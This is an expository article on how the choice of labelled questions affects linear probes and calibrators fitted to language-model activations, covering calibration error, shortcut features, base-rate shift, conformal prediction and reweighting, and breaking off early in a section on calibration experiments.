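# How the choice of calibration and probing questions shapes what a probe learns about an AI model

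## Probes, calibrators and the questions used to fit them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit on an AI model's internal activations, or sometimes on its answers, to predict a property such as whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer to a question is correct. A calibrator is a function that turns a raw confidence score, from a probe or from the model itself, into a probability of being correct. Researchers fit both on a set of labelled questions, and their choice of questions affects which property the probe detects and where its probabilities can be trusted.

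Probes are useful in practice because they are fast. A probe needs only one pass of the model over the question, and it can flag a likely error before the model produces any text. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, give the example of a medical model that confidently produces a plausible but wrong dosage. A clinic that wanted to send doubtful answers to a doctor would need to know how often answers with a score of 0.9 are correct, as well as which answers are more doubtful than others.

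### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, which many papers call "hidden states". Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers need a tool to find out what information they represent.

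Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed studying a model's intermediate layers with linear classifiers, which they called probes. They worked with image classifiers, fitted a separate probe to each layer, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same object. A probe has its own parameters, and fitting them does not change the model.

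The recipe for a truth probe starts with labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with a correct country in some rows and a wrong one in others. They ran each statement through the model and stored one vector for it, always from the same layer and the same position. For LLaMA-2-13B they took layer 15 and the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence, because swapping activations around that position between a true and a false prompt had changed the model's verdict. This gives a table of pairs $(h_i, y_i)$, where $h_i$ is the vector and $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ for the formula

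$$\hat p = \sigma(z), \qquad z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $z$ is the logit, which can take any value, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average of $-[y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)]$ over the fitting set, the labelled examples used to train the probe. This loss is much larger for confident mistakes. For a false statement, it is 0.92 if $\hat p$ is 0.6 and 4.6 if $\hat p$ is 0.99. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and then read $\hat p$ for a new statement as the probability that it is true. Marks and Tegmark also tried a version without optimisation, in which $w$ is the mean vector of the true statements minus the mean vector of the false ones, and it classified about as well.

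For question answering, *LUMOS* (2026) presents each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, taken where possible from the model's own wrong generations, and stores the vector for the answer's last token. Another design labels the model's own outputs right or wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for models that compare two responses and pick the better one, and its probe predicts whether the pick was correct. Pairing each question with a right and a wrong answer makes half of the examples positive regardless of what the model knows, whereas the share of positives among the model's own outputs depends on how hard the questions are for that model.

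Most of this work uses linear probes, partly because labelled sets are small. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of probe, using 600 examples per domain for fitting and 400 for testing. It reports that linear models were the best calibrated and that neural networks with one or two hidden layers raised calibration error substantially in every domain.

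### Ranking and calibration

Two separate questions arise about any set of scores. One is whether correct cases score above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The other is whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A score is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

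If a probe is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 cases it scores at 0.8 should turn out positive. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this probability over a distribution of inputs and labels, so the same probe can be calibrated on one population of questions but not on another.

No finite sample can check the equation at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the cases into $M$ bins by score and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

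$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average score in the bin and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct (for a truth probe, the share that are true). The result depends somewhat on the bins: Guo and colleagues used 15, Mishra and colleagues 10. ECE also drops the sign of the gap. Overconfidence, the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers when that difference is positive, keeps it.

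A probe can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it scores eight answers, giving the four wrong ones 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the four right ones 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.945 and only half of the answers are right. With ten equal bins, all eight fall into the top one, so ECE is 0.445. A probe that gives every answer 0.5 has an ECE of 0 on this set, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Measures that combine ranking and calibration can also mislead. One is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. According to the manual of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, one probe can have a better Brier score than another because it ranks much better, even though it is worse calibrated.

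Real probes show a milder form of the same thing. Mishra and colleagues fitted probes on four open models with 400 medical exam questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on held-out questions in the same textbook style. Llama-3-8B, the best of the four, still had an ECE of 0.199 on those questions, compared with the conventional threshold of 0.05 for good calibration. The raw ECE averaged 0.341 across all four models and four writing styles.

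### Three ways to build a calibrator

A calibrator adjusts a probe's scores without changing the probe, using a calibration set of questions for which both the scores and the correct answers are known.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number $T$, so the new probability is $\sigma(z/T)$. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from 0.5. Guo and colleagues found it the most effective method on the image classifiers of 2017. It cannot move a score across 0.5, so the four wrong answers in the toy case above would still score above 0.5 at any temperature.

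Platt scaling adds an offset $b$ to give $\sigma(az + b)$, and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the same loss as logistic regression. The offset changes which score maps to a probability of 0.5, so the calibrator can correct a probe whose scores are all too high. If $a$ is positive, the order of the cases doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

Isotonic regression replaces the S-shaped curve with the non-decreasing step function that has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. It can fit a distortion of almost any shape, but it can also fit noise. On the eight toy answers, it would assign 0 to the lower four scores and 1 to the upper four, which fits those eight perfectly but would give a far too confident prediction for a ninth.

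Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression by the distortions they suit and the amount of data they require. More recent studies disagree about how much data isotonic regression needs. Mishra and colleagues had roughly a hundred statements for each calibrator. Platt scaling reduced their mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, calibrated the probabilities that models gave to their own answers to arithmetic word problems, and isotonic regression often worked well with 50 examples. The two studies calibrated different kinds of raw scores, so the number of examples that was enough in one is a poor guide to the number needed in the other.

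Two terms in this literature have a second meaning. "Calibration data" also means the sample texts that engineers run through a model while compressing it to lower numerical precision, as in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). "Probing questions" can also mean follow-up questions put to the model after its answer, in which case the classifier's input is the model's replies rather than the model's activations.

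### What a question set is for

Researchers can use a labelled set to fit the probe, to fit the calibrator or a decision threshold, or to test the result. A poorly chosen set causes different problems in each of these uses.

The fitting set determines the direction $w$. If some other feature matches the label throughout the set, the regression can't separate the two, and the probe may track the wrong property. Marks and Tegmark measured one such feature, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement as a piece of text. It correlated with truth at 0.85 on the plain city statements and at −0.63 on the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe fitted only on the plain statements could do well by tracking likely text, but it would then go wrong on the negations. Researchers can also introduce shortcuts by accident. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite their questions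 and answers in several styles, and it tended to make the correct answers longer. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten versions, not far from the probes themselves. That doesn't prove that the probes relied on length, but good scores on those versions alone could not rule it out.

The calibration set is used after $w$ is fixed. A bad one leaves the ranking more or less intact but makes the probabilities wrong, or sets a threshold that flags far too many answers or hardly any. The standard methods assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. Changing the questions can change the calibrator substantially. Ma and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answers were true and fitted Platt scaling to the result, once on GSM8K, where the model got 82% right, and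 once on the harder GSMHard, where it got 35%. The slopes were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.57, but the offsets were 0.48 and −1.74. If $z$ is taken as the log-odds of the raw score, a raw score of 0.88 becomes about 0.82 with the GSM8K calibrator and about 0.35 with the GSMHard one.

Thresholds vary in the same way. For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on questions in a patient's words, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. They let the layer differ between styles, which may account for part of the variation.

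The calibration set also has to be separate from the set used to fit the probe, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* states. A probe makes fewer mistakes on the examples it was fitted on than on new ones, so a calibrator fitted on those same examples would be overconfident.

A test set affects what people believe about a probe, not the probe itself. It should represent the target questions, the ones the probe will be used on, because an easy test set can make an overconfident method look well calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues had one judge model, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, state its confidence in words. The expected calibration error (ECE) of those statements was 0.263 on the hard benchmark JudgeBench but 0.007 on RewardBench, where judges are right much more often. The ECE of their probe, which gives more cautious scores, rose from 0.135 on JudgeBench to 0.190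 on RewardBench.

Reusing the test set to make choices inflates results too. As a check, Mishra and colleagues fitted probes on shuffled labels. Such probes should perform at chance, an AUROC of 0.5, and their average over all layers was 0.488. When they kept only the best layer for each test condition, the averages rose to between 0.54 and 0.58, and one probe reached 0.62. *LUMOS* avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate development set.

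### Confident and uncertain regions

Scores also divide the questions into a confident region, where the score is near 0 or 1, and an uncertain region in between. A model can get many questions in the confident region wrong. On GSMHard, Ma and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's confidence as the average probability of the final-answer tokens and found an ECE of 0.622. The model got 35% of the answers right. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.97, and nearly all of its errors were in the confident region.

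Probes can also give wrong answers high scores. On one exam question about p-values, the Llama-3-8B probe of Mishra and colleagues assigned a score of 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the correct one. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which look less certain, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

Yang and colleagues point out, for hard examples in their own setting, that a model can be wrong by a wide margin without hesitating between the options. Collecting questions that the model gets wrong therefore produces a different set from collecting questions on which it wavers. This complicates coverage, the extent to which a question set includes labelled cases from every region and type of target question. A set may contain hundreds of confident cases but almost none that are both confident and wrong, which are the cases that reveal overconfidence. Ma and colleagues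 had this problem with their easier datasets, where small random calibration sets consisted largely of confident right answers.

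## The statistics of fitting on a selected set of questions

A poorly chosen question set can make a probe or calibrator unreliable in at least four ways. The fitting set may not determine which feature the probe picks up. The calibration set may contain too few hard questions, a different share of positive cases from the target questions, or none of the rare errors that matter most. All four problems can be derived with a few lines of probability, and small invented numbers show how large the effects can be.

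### A fitting set that leaves the feature undetermined

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on 50 true statements, all affirmative ("Paris is in France"), and 50 false ones, all negated ("Paris is not in France"). A probe that tracks truth classifies all 100 correctly, and so does a probe that only tracks whether the statement contains "not". On a test set with 25 true affirmative, 25 true negated, 25 false affirmative and 25 false negated statements, the first probe still classifies all 100 correctly, but the second classifies only the 50 true affirmative and false negated statements correctly.

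To see which rule logistic regression favours, reduce the activations to two numbers. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $g$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let the activation vector be $h = (At, Bg)$. The constants $A$ and $B$ stand for how strongly the model's activations vary with each feature. By symmetry the offset is zero, and the logit is

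$$z = w_1 A t + w_2 B g.$$

In the fitting set $g$ always equals $t$, so $z = (w_1 A + w_2 B)\,t$ and the loss depends only on the sum $c = w_1 A + w_2 B$. Every way of dividing $c$ between the two features fits equally well. The usual penalty on large weights breaks the tie, because it selects the division with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$:

$$w_1 = \frac{cA}{A^2+B^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{cB}{A^2+B^2}.$$

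Truth then contributes $cA^2/(A^2+B^2)$ to the size of the logit and negation contributes $cB^2/(A^2+B^2)$, so the probe uses each feature in proportion to the square of its size. If $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $c = 4$, truth contributes 0.8 and negation 3.2. A true negated statement gets a logit of 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, or a 0.08 probability of being true, and a false affirmative statement gets a probability of 0.92. Accuracy on the crossed set is 50%. If the sizes were swapped, it would be 100%, and the researcher can't tell from the fitting set which case applies.

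Dropping the penalty doesn't help. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. In the two-number model this is the same direction as before. They also proved that the weights keep growing as training continues, which drives the scores on the fitting set towards 0 and 1. So a probe that uses the wrong mixture of features can also produce very confident scores.

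More data of the same kind changes none of this. With 5,000 affirmative truths and 5,000 negated falsehoods, $g$ still equals $t$ in every row and the average loss is the same function of $c$. Both rules also score 100% on a held-out set built in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when many distinct solutions do equally well on held-out data from the same source. It argues that the procedure then returns an arbitrary one of these solutions, which may behave very differently in use from the others.

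In the noiseless two-number model, a single true negated statement would force an unpenalised regression to put all the weight on truth. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a few exceptions have much less effect there. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial dataset in which one feature always matched the label. A second feature, the shortcut, was ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of the fitting cases. The remaining 298 dimensions were noise. A linear model fitted on 1,000 cases reached 100% accuracy on the fitting set. Its accuracy was less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, although the first feature still matched the label in every case.

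The model classified most cases with the shortcut and memorised the hundred or so exceptions by their noise. Memorising can require a smaller change to the weights than using the right feature, because the noise in each exception points in its own direction and a small adjustment fits it. Memorising is probably even easier for probes, because many fitting sets contain only a few hundred statements, and in thousands of dimensions a linear rule can nearly always separate a few hundred vectors, whatever their labels.

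Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied how well a feature predicts the label and, separately, how available it is, for instance how large it is in the input. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer over-relied on the more available feature, sometimes when it was the worse predictor, but linear models showed relatively little of this bias. Linear models probably showed less bias here than in Puli and colleagues' work because the classes were not separable. Both features were noisy, so no linear rule could fit every case. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and making a feature ten times larger only makes its weight ten times smaller. Size matters when the classes are separable or the weights are penalized, and at least one of these is true for most probes.

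Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured the effect in language models. He fitted linear probes for several properties on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then edited the input texts so that only a second, irrelevant property changed. In one test, the probes predicted whether an Amazon review was negative, and the irrelevant property was whether the reviewers referred to themselves ("I", "my"). The two are almost unrelated in natural reviews, since 66% of negative and 68% of positive ones use the first person. Klein resampled the fitting reviews so that the two properties agreed in 90% of cases. Adding or removing a first-person reference then moved the scores of the more accurate probes by a median of 12% to 17% of the average gap between the scores of negative and positive reviews. Most of this shift disappeared when he fitted the probes on reviews without the correlation, so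 most of the dependence came from the fitting set.

A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it also responded to an irrelevant property. On Qwen, some probes for the quality of a restaurant's service had statistically equivalent AUROCs, but changing only what the review said about the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Across Klein's settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the irrelevant property ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Two language models judged his edits and often disagreed, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise reports that linear concept probes often classify well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

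Balancing the fitting set doesn't always fully solve the problem. In the restaurant reviews, the activation directions for service and food overlapped, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83. After Klein removed the correlation from the fitting data, edits about food still shifted the best Qwen probes' service scores by 2% to 28% of the gap.

### A different share of hard questions

A calibrator's only input is the score, so it assigns the same probability to easy and hard questions that get the same score. The right value for that probability depends on how many of each there are.

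Let a model give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and let 95% of its answers to easy questions and 55% of its answers to hard ones be correct. If a fraction $q$ of the questions is hard, accuracy is

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.55q = 0.95 - 0.40q.$$

On a calibration set of 90% easy and 10% hard questions, the model's accuracy is 0.91, so the calibrator maps a confidence of 0.9 to 0.91 and is perfectly calibrated on that mix. If the target questions are 30% easy and 70% hard, accuracy falls to 0.67 and the calibrator is overconfident by 0.24, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of question has not changed. A calibrator fitted on the harder mix and used on the easier one would be underconfident by the same amount.

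The perfect calibration on the original mix was itself an average of two errors. The calibrator was 0.04 too low on the easy questions and 0.36 too high on the hard ones, and these cancel at nine to one. In general, for a score $s$ and a type of question $d$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sum_d P(\text{correct} \mid s, d)\,P(d \mid s).$$

The calibrator estimates the left side, which changes with the mix $P(d \mid s)$ unless accuracy at a given score is the same for every type. For example, a calibrated model that scored its easy answers 0.95 and its hard ones 0.55 would stay calibrated on any mixture of the two. The risk of miscalibration therefore depends both on how far the difficulty changes and on how much of the difficulty is not reflected in the score.

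The same thing happens to a fitted temperature. Take questions with two options and a model whose raw confidence is always 0.99, a logit of $\ln 99 = 4.60$. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, the average loss after scaling is

$$-a \ln \sigma(4.60/T) - (1-a)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(4.60/T)\bigr),$$

and it is smallest where $\sigma(4.60/T) = a$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{4.60}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

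At 90% accuracy the denominator is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ and $T$ is about 2.1. At 60% it is $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ and $T$ is about 11.3. A researcher who fitted the temperature on the easier set and used it on the harder one would report a confidence of 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time. As accuracy falls toward 50%, the temperature goes to infinity, and below 50% no positive temperature makes confidence match accuracy.

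In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) explain the dependence by splitting the loss into the parts from correct and wrong answers. At a raw confidence of 0.99, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the loss and a wrong one adds 4.6. Raising the temperature reduces the loss on wrong answers and increases it on correct ones, so the best temperature depends on the ratio of wrong to correct answers, which they call the difficulty of the set. This ratio is 0.11 at 90% accuracy and 0.67 at 60%. Their experiments, described in the next section, vary it directly.

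### A different base rate

The base rate is the share of positive cases. Pairing each question with a right and a wrong answer fixes it at one half in the fitting set, but it can be very different when the probe is used. For example, a probe for deceptive replies might be used where only one reply in a hundred is deceptive.

Bayes' theorem shows what this does to the score. Write $\pi$ for the base rate. For an activation vector $h$,

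$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid h)}{P(Y=0 \mid h)} = \frac{p(h \mid Y=1)}{p(h \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common this vector is among positive cases than among negative ones. It doesn't depend on $\pi$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a calibrated probe's logit is then the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log-odds of the base rate. Moving from a base rate of $\pi_{\text{fit}}$ to one of $\pi_{\text{target}}$ replaces only the second term:

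$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{fit}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}}{1-\pi_{\text{target}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{fit}}}{1-\pi_{\text{fit}}}.$$

For a probe fitted on balanced classes, the last term is zero. An output of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.20. If 1% of the target cases are positive, the correction is $\ln(1/99) = -4.60$, which lowers the logit to −2.40 and the probability to 0.083.

Counting cases gives the same result. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative. Suppose 9% of the positive cases and 1% of the negative cases get a score of 0.9, which is the nine-to-one ratio that the score implies on balanced classes. Then 9 positive cases and 99 negative cases get that score, so the fraction that are positive is 9/108, or 0.083. The probe would have to output 0.99 for a case to be as likely positive as negative.

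The correction adds the same number to every logit, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. This is why a probe with a high AUROC on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms in use.

The two calibrators that Ma and colleagues fitted on GSM8K and GSMHard match this formula surprisingly well. The log-odds of the model's accuracy on the two datasets are 1.52 and −0.62. If the datasets differed only in the share of right answers, the calibrators would have equal slopes and offsets that differ by 2.14. The fitted slopes were nearly equal, and the offsets differed by 2.22. Almost the whole difference between these calibrators looks like a change of base rate, though one pair of datasets can't establish a rule.

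The formula assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same in the fitting set as they do in use. That is doubtful when a researcher has written the wrong answers by hand, since the model's own mistakes may produce different activations. The formula also requires a good estimate of the target base rate. If the rate in the example were 2% instead of 1%, the corrected probability would be 0.16, nearly twice as high.

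### Covariate, base-rate and concept shift

Statisticians classify these changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ stays fixed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ the same. Base-rate shift, which many papers call label shift, changes $P(Y)$ but not $P(X \mid Y)$. Concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same input can have a different label. For example, a statement about who holds an office can be true one year and false the next, and a language model can, after an update, get a question wrong that it used to answer correctly.

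Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what one takes as the input. In the example with easy and hard questions, the chance of a correct answer to any given question stayed the same, so with the question as the input, this is covariate shift. But the calibrator receives only the score, and the chance that an answer scored 0.9 was correct fell from 0.91 to 0.67. With the score as the input, this is concept shift. A researcher who knows only the scores therefore can't detect or undo it, but one who also knows which questions are hard can do both.

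The negation example is also covariate shift, because whether a statement is true does not depend on which set it is in. An added difficulty is that two of the four kinds of statement never occur in the fitting set.

### Errors too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are confident errors, meaning that the score is near 1 and the answer is wrong. A researcher labels 50 random questions for calibration. The chance that the sample contains no confident error is

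$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

So about one researcher in three would see no errors in the confident region. Isotonic regression would then assign a probability of 1 to the highest scores. Platt scaling would have to extrapolate from errors at lower scores, and if the sample contained no errors at all, the fitted offset would grow without limit.

Zero observed errors still carry some information. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent random cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a researcher can't reject at the 5% level solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

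$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a probe makes no confident errors on n random questions, the 95% upper bound on its rate of confident errors is about 3/n. After 50 questions without a confident error, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes about 150 questions without one, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Estimating the rate takes more questions than ruling it out. If the rate is 2%, even 1,000 random questions would yield only about 20 confident errors, give or take 4 or 5.

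The rule assumes independent draws from the target questions. Fifty statements about cities made from one template are closer to a handful of independent draws, because a model that handles one of them tends to handle the rest. Testing on questions about cities, however many, also can't put a limit on the error rate for questions about drug doses.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction appears to avoid these problems because its guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution. It outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but the term used here is "hit rate", to avoid confusion with the coverage of a question set.

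*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction. The method needs a function that measures how badly an answer fits a question, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to a multiple-choice option. The researcher computes this misfit for the correct answer to each of $n$ calibration questions, sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option whose misfit is no greater than that value.

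With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new question's misfit is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 values, so it falls within the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. The proof doesn't require a good model, although a bad one produces larger sets.

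Small calibration sets limit the method much as they limit the rule of three. With 50 questions and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold would be the 51st smallest of 50 values, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must contain every option. Avoiding this at a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 calibration questions. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99, the true hit rate at $\alpha = 0.1$ is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

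A more serious problem is that the guarantee is only an average over questions. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts ranges for patients' blood pressure that are right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for everyone else.

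Barber and colleagues show that one way to guarantee a 95% hit rate in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients is to use a method with an overall hit rate of 99.5%. Its overall miss rate is 0.5%, so even if all its misses fell in one group with a tenth of the patients, that group's miss rate would be 5%. This makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. Requiring the hit rate to hold for every individual value of a continuous feature makes the expected length of the ranges infinite.

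A short list of groups chosen in advance is much easier to handle. A researcher can run the procedure separately for easy and hard questions, or for each medical specialty, as long as every group has enough calibration questions.

The average hit rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions are easy, and the sets contain the right answer for 94% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones. The overall hit rate is then 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90, the guaranteed rate. If 70% of the target questions are hard, it falls to 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.66. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the calibration and target questions are no longer exchangeable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments on language models in which the sets were too small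 when calibration and test questions differed.

Guarantees for calibrators also depend on the choice of questions. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fit isotonic regression to whether two of a model's answers to the same question agree, and prove a bound on the calibration error with respect to that agreement. They note that the bound doesn't apply if the test questions differ from the calibration questions. When they fitted a calibrator for token probabilities on one set of maths problems and applied it to another, its expected calibration error with respect to correctness was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities.

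### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting counts some calibration questions more than others so that the weighted set resembles the target questions. Each question gets the weight

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{share of such questions among the target questions}}{\text{share of such questions in the calibration set}}.$$

In the example with a 90/10 calibration set and a 30/70 target, easy questions get a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and hard ones get 0.7/0.1 = 7. The weighted accuracy is 0.67, and a calibrator fitted with these weights gives the right average on the target questions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the same ratio to weight the misfit values, which restores the conformal guarantee if the ratio is known and $P(Y \mid X)$ hasn't changed.

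*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting makes the hit rate more variable, as if there were fewer calibration questions. The usual measure of the effective number of questions is $(\sum r_i)^2 / \sum r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the weight on question $i$. For 100 questions, 90 of them easy, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 500, so the effective number is 20. Most of the result depends on the ten hard questions, and the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 0.11.

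The weights are also hard to determine for text. A researcher who has difficulty labels for all questions can calculate them by counting. Without those labels, the researcher has to estimate how much more common each prompt is in one set than in the other, which Lin and colleagues consider infeasible for raw text. They instead turn the prompts into shorter numerical vectors and estimate the ratio from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish calibration prompts from target prompts. Even then, the ratio for a new prompt can be so large that the prediction set grows to include every answer. They therefore replace that one weight with a number that depends only on the calibration prompts, and report more reliable hit rates than the standard method on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The method needs prompts from the target set, but not their labels.

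A change in base rate is the easiest kind of shift to correct, since the log-odds correction requires only one number from the target, its base rate. Weighting the positive and negative cases in a calibration set has the same effect.

Reweighting does not help when the fitting set leaves a feature undetermined. In the negation example, true negated statements make up a quarter of the crossed set and none of the fitting set, so their weight would be 0.25 divided by 0. Changing the weights of the other statements does not separate truth from negation, because each statement pushes the probe toward the same mixture of the two. The researcher has to add true negated statements and false affirmative ones.

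Weighting may help little even when the fitting set has a few such statements. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights don't change the linear classifier that training converges to if the fitting set is separable, but do change it otherwise. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights also affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded once the network could separate the training data. A penalty on large weights restored part of the effect. For a probe with thousands of dimensions fitted to a few hundred statements, counting five negated truths twenty times each is therefore a weak substitute for writing a hundred different ones. Reweighting works much better for a calibrator, which has only one or two parameters and normally can't separate right answers from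 wrong ones.

If the calibration set contains no confident errors, the researcher also needs new questions, because there are no such errors to weight. New questions and weights work well together here. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and 2% of all its answers are confident errors, so that 4% of the confident answers are wrong. A random sample of 150 questions would yield about 75 confident answers, about 3 of them wrong. If the researcher instead labels 150 confident answers, the expected number of errors rises to 6, and the chance of finding none drops from about 5% to 0.2%. Weights can then return confident answers to their true share of one half, provided that the researcher has also labelled some uncertain answers. A later section covers how to plan this kind of labelling.

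Correcting for concept shift requires new labels. If the facts or the model's answers have changed, the old labels are wrong for the new situation, and reweighting them only makes the probe fit the old relationship more precisely.

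## Experiments that change the difficulty of the calibration set

In theory, a calibrator depends on the share of wrong answers in its calibration set, but only experiments can show how much this matters for real models. The simplest experiments change only this share and keep the model and the type of question fixed.

### Resampling one calibration set

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried this on ResNet-152, an image classifier. They split the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, into a calibration half of 25,000 images and a test half. The classifier's ratio of wrong to right answers on the calibration half was 0.27, an accuracy of about 79%. They then selected images from that half to build new calibration sets with other ratios. On each set they fitted temperature scaling and Spline, which fits a smooth curve from scores to probabilities, and measured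 ECE on the test half. Both methods did best when the ratio was close to 0.27 and got worse as it moved away.

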